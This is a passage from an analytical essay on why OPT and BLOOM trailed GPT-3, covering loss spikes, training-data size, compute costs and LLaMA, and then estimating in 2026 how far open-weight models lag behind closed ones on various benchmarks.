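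The true harm to the model may be smaller still. *Spike No More* (2023) finds that normalizing the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, helps to prevent spikes and so allows a higher learning rate, which improves the model. Le Scao and colleagues generally kept the learning rate fixed in their tests, so they would have missed that benefit.

BigScience's comparison with OPT makes the layer look even less important. On English tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT with no examples in the prompt but matched or beat it with one. Many scores were close to chance, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of BLOOM's weakness in English was limited to prompts without examples.

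### Did instability make OPT worse?

Yang and Fu both suspected that instability had hurt OPT. But across the large models, smoother training did not go with better results. PaLM had about 20 spikes in its training loss and the best scores. BLOOM had only one spike and recovered quickly, but it was the weakest in English. The models differ in too many ways for this pattern to prove much, but it doesn't support Yang's explanation.

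Controlled studies have found specific causes of loss spikes, but they don't explain OPT's. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) examined Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Adam keeps a running average of recent squared gradients (a gradient measures how the loss changes as the parameters change) and takes larger steps when that average is small. If the gradients shrink for a while, the average decays, the steps grow and the loss can spike. A setting called β₂ controls how slowly old gradients fade from the average. In a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the default of 0.999 produced multiple spikes, and lower values produced fewer. OPT and BLOOM both used 0.95, so this setting can't explain why OPT's training was less stable than BLOOM's. OPT's number format and higher learning rate are more likely reasons.

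Recent developers treat spikes as a routine nuisance. *Every FLOP Counts* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect the model, from wide ones, which can lower test scores to near-random levels. The Ling team found spikes hard to eliminate. Its software skips the affected update, requeues the data and, if the spike persists, lowers the learning rate for that step. Meta's engineers made similar but much longer interventions by hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, reports loss spikes and rollbacks in the training of the largest, which has 375 billion parameters. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps to make rollbacks convenient. It also changed the data mixture partway through training, which was a bigger intervention than most of those Yang criticises, but a planned one. *COPUS* reports only narrow spikes in its experiments,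 all of which passed without intervention.

Meta's team went back to checkpoints from before each divergence, so the finished OPT avoided the worst of the damage, but it was still trained with the changed settings. If those settings hurt the model, the lower learning rate is the most plausible cause, because OPT trained on a fixed 300 billion tokens and a model that takes smaller steps may learn less from the same text.

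Testing this would require training a second OPT-175B on the same data without the changes, and a run with the original settings might have failed before finishing. Zhang and colleagues report that the learning rate changes clearly affected perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, but they had no unchanged run to compare with. It would make sense to compare the two runs' final perplexity, because *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023), a study of OPT's saved checkpoints, found that perplexity predicts how well a model learns from examples in its prompt.

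Comparing models within the OPT family provides a weaker test. According to Teague, the 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable than the 175-billion one. If instability did serious harm, the 66-billion model should perform below the trend of the other models. Zhang and colleagues say that OPT's average zero-shot performance largely matches GPT-3's across model sizes, and they mention no dip at 66 billion in their discussion. The link between changes made during training and OPT's quality therefore remains a correlation from a single run.

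Instability may have done more harm before the final run began. Meta's team dropped much of the Pile partly because of gradient spikes in early tests. While trying to stabilize an earlier run, the team also switched OPT's activation function, a simple operation inside each layer, from GELU to ReLU. Yang considers GELU the better choice.

### Too little text

Yang's last suggestion is that GPT-3 and PaLM benefited from more training on larger collections of text. The first two columns of numbers below are Yang's, in billions of tokens, and the rest are calculated from them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

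| Model | Tokens in corpus | Tokens seen | Passes over the corpus | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 780 | 770 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 | 500 | 300 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| OPT | 180 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| BLOOM | 341 | 366 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

OPT and GPT-3 have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, so the token count can't explain why OPT would do worse. BLOOM was trained on more text than GPT-3 and with more compute. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which is a good reason for its higher scores, but it was trained on the least text of the four relative to its size.

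OPT did repeat its training text more than GPT-3. It went over its text 1.7 times on average, while GPT-3 saw only about 60% of its available text overall. OpenAI deliberately repeated its best sources, but GPT-3 still saw more distinct text than OPT. OPT's 1.7 passes probably did little direct harm, judging by the *Pythia* models that repeated the deduplicated Pile to a similar extent. The material missing from OPT's smaller corpus, especially books, matters more.

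All four models were trained on too little text for their size, according to a 2022 result from Google DeepMind known as Chinchilla, after the model used to test it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to increase model size and training text together, whereas earlier work had favoured size. Le Scao and colleagues, using the older approach, had estimated that BLOOM's budget would best suit 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. They report that the Chinchilla result instead implied about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

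That is 20 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM would each have needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, and PaLM nearly 11 trillion. They were trained on between 7% and 10% of that. Tsinghua KEG cites an even higher ratio, 4 trillion tokens for the 130 billion parameters of GLM-130B.

BigScience learned of the result while BLOOM was in training and added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. It could hardly have followed the advice in full, because it did not have a trillion tokens of good multilingual text. Developers planning a new model could instead build a smaller one and train it for longer, as Meta did with LLaMA, released less than two weeks after Yang's essay. Developers have since used far more tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or nearly 700 per parameter. Short training thus explains why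 all the models of 2020 to 2022 performed worse than they could have with the same compute, but not why a copy of GPT-3 would do worse than GPT-3, which was also trained too briefly.

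## What the essay implied about open and closed models

Yang's essay is mainly about training, but it also discusses who could build a model like GPT-3. Yang wrote that GPT-3 and PaLM were hard to reproduce because OpenAI and Google had released neither their training data nor the details of how they prepared it. Yang saw the cost of repeated attempts as the other obstacle. At the end of the essay, Yang wrote that Google probably had a stronger base model than OpenAI and might soon match ChatGPT.

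### The price of another attempt

Estimates from late 2022 put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, and OPT's at about $1.7 million. The GPT-3 figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. OPT cost less mainly because Meta used A100 chips, which can be several times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. With failed runs and preliminary experiments included, the estimated totals are roughly $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT.

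At these prices, repeated attempts were out of reach for most university groups, as Yang thought. They were affordable for a large technology company.

Training a smaller model was also a cheaper option, which Yang's essay doesn't discuss because it covers only models of about GPT-3's size or larger. Under the Chinchilla result, a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3 with a third of the computing. By the same estimates, that run would cost about $0.3 million on a developer's own chips, or $1 million on rented ones.

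### LLaMA

Meta took almost exactly this route. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, all trained only on publicly available data. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the largest on 1.4 trillion. The scores below are percentages, and the prompts contained no examples unless the table gives a number of them.

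| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-13B | PaLM (540B) | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts from memory, 64 examples) | 29.9 | 31.9 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
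| MMLU (exam questions, 5 examples) | 43.9 | 46.9 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven commonsense tests for which both had scores, and lost the other two by about a point each. It won narrowly on ARC Challenge, where OPT had clearly trailed. Yang's complaint about narrow testing still partly applies, because Touvron and colleagues did not test translation. But they did test factual recall, one of the abilities missing from OPT's main comparison.

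"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" gives no accuracy scores for OPT-175B. The 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 26.1% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%, while LLaMA-33B scored 57.8%. With instruction tuning, the OPT model reached 43.2%, which is still less than LLaMA-13B scored without it.

Training LLaMA-13B took about 0.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens (6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion). GPT-3 took 3.2 × 10²³, so Meta had matched it with about a quarter of the computing. LLaMA-13B's training run used 135,168 chip-hours, a sixth as many as OPT's. A cluster of 1,000 A100s could supply those hours in under six days, and they would cost about $280,000 at the hourly rate implied by the OPT estimate.

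This is strong evidence that secrecy does not explain the weak scores. Meta trained its own classifier to select web pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, so it did not need OpenAI's filter. It also borrowed three design changes from published work on GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo, an earlier open model. Secrecy still prevented an exact copy of GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI had the same data.

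The cost explanation still holds, in a weaker form. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing all four models occupied 2,048 A100s for about five months, roughly five times the computing that Yang thought a single OPT-sized run required. The four final runs used less than a third of the total. Touvron and colleagues also thank two members of the OPT team for help with deduplication, so Meta's earlier attempt contributed to the later one. A university group could have afforded to repeat the 13-billion-parameter run much more easily than to do the work that led up to it.

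LLaMA's results don't show which of Yang's technical explanations was right, because Meta changed the data, the architecture and the length of training together. LLaMA-13B was trained on about 77 tokens per parameter, against 1.7 for GPT-3 and OPT, and that alone could account for much of its success. The results are still compatible with the idea that a lack of books hurt OPT. Books made up only 4.5% of LLaMA's training text, but 4.5% of a trillion tokens is 45 billion, which is close to the roughly 48 billion tokens of books used to train GPT-3 and far more than the perhaps 6 billion used for OPT. Touvron and colleagues suspected that LLaMA-65B trailed PaLM on MMLU because it was trained on too few books and academic papers.

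LLaMA was of limited use to readers who wanted to build a product. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions*, a 2024 survey, notes that Meta licensed the models for research only.

### How close LLaMA came to GPT-3.5

In May 2023, Fu returned to the comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), which collected 19 models' scores on tests of multi-step reasoning and knowledge. Fu and colleagues described LLaMA-65B as close to code-davinci-002, which they regarded as the base of the GPT-3.5 series, and suggested that human feedback training could bring LLaMA-65B near ChatGPT's level.

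| Model | GSM8k (maths word problems) | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.9 | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |

LLaMA-65B was "close" only on MMLU. It was 16 points behind on maths and solved half as many programming problems. Fu and colleagues attributed the maths gap to a lack of code in LLaMA's training data, but 4.5% of that data came from GitHub, so LLaMA was trained on some code, though possibly too little.

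Even the MMLU scores are hard to compare, because most come from other papers with different test procedures. Touvron and colleagues cite 77.4% for code-davinci-002, which would put LLaMA-65B 14 points behind. Still, the best open model was now being compared with GPT-3.5 rather than the 2020 GPT-3, and it was a much better starting point for the tuning Fu proposed than OPT had been.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

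Researchers now usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

For example, the best open-weight model on April 20, 2026 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with an ECI of 151.6. Closed models had passed that score on November 18, 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so the lag was five months. The lag would keep growing until a better open model appeared.

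Epoch's headline figure comes from a more lenient test. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as caught up if the model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

The choice of test matters just as much. GLM-5.2 is a good example because several groups measured it soon after its release in June 2026. Its developer, Z.ai, was formerly called Zhipu AI and had worked on GLM-130B.

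- *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, measured overall ability and, separately, skill at cyberattacks.
- Britain's AI Security Institute also tested cyber skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measure | Closed model used for comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
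|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| ECI, without the allowance for uncertainty | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 months |

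Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about two months behind American models on the benchmarks its developer chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which included non-public tests. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44% on PortBench, an unpublished programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

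CAISI combines its test results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's rescaled ability scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what the models can do.

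*How far behind are open models?* also found a larger lag on private tests, at 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 on public ones, across 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that its figure may be too low because of this difference and because closed developers don't always release their best models. Six to eight months is therefore a more believable estimate of the general gap in mid-2026 than four.

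Results on a single kind of task can be misleading. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding in July. But a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. *On Kimi K3* estimates that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

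It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months over a period that began in January 2023. The periods overlap, so much of the difference must come from the method. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that benchmarks age, so one fixed set can't compare models fairly across several years.

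The trend on cyber tasks is clearer but not settled. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used different tests and found no further narrowing. The newest general estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of December 3.

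All these lags are far shorter than the one Yang wrote about. In early February 2023, the best public models roughly matched a version of GPT-3 that was almost three years old.

### Matching scores without sharing the recipe

A model can match another's scores without outsiders learning how either was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Users of such models can't repeat the training or find out how different data would have changed the result.

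Some developers also take a shortcut called distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *On Kimi K3* describes Kimi K3 as partly distilled and probably better on benchmarks than in practical use. A distilled model can reach high scores even if its developer doesn't know how the stronger model was made, so its success is weak evidence that outsiders have worked out how to build such a model independently.

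Fully open models best address Yang's complaint about secrecy. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. With projects such as this one, Olmo 3 and Comma, outsiders can change one part of the recipe and train again to test explanations like Yang's directly, as *Pythia* did for deduplication. But the lags above are for open-weight models, and fully open ones are probably further behind.

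By this standard, the reproductions that Yang called failures compare well with many later successes. Yang could diagnose mistakes in OPT and BLOOM because Meta and BigScience had disclosed so much about how they built the models.

### The forecast about Google

Yang based the forecast on MMLU, where Flan-PaLM had beaten OpenAI's latest InstructGPT model, and made it conditional on OpenAI already selling its strongest model. OpenAI almost certainly had a stronger model that it wasn't yet selling, because GPT-4 came out 30 days after Yang's essay.

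The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because it compared tuned models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Flan-PaLM leads text-davinci-003 by 70.9% to 64.6% on MMLU. Among the base models, code-davinci-002 is slightly ahead of PaLM on MMLU, by 64.5% to 62.9%, and far ahead on maths and programming. Google's advantage on MMLU probably came more from its tuning than from its base model.

Yang's prediction about ChatGPT held up better. By May 2023 Google had PaLM-2, which scored 78.3% on MMLU and 80.7% on GSM8k, ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo on both. These scores are for the underlying model, so they don't show that Google's chatbot was as good to use as ChatGPT, but they fit the prediction that Google would soon have what it needed.

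Catching up with OpenAI's best model took much longer. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for even four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (150.5), but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher about three weeks later.
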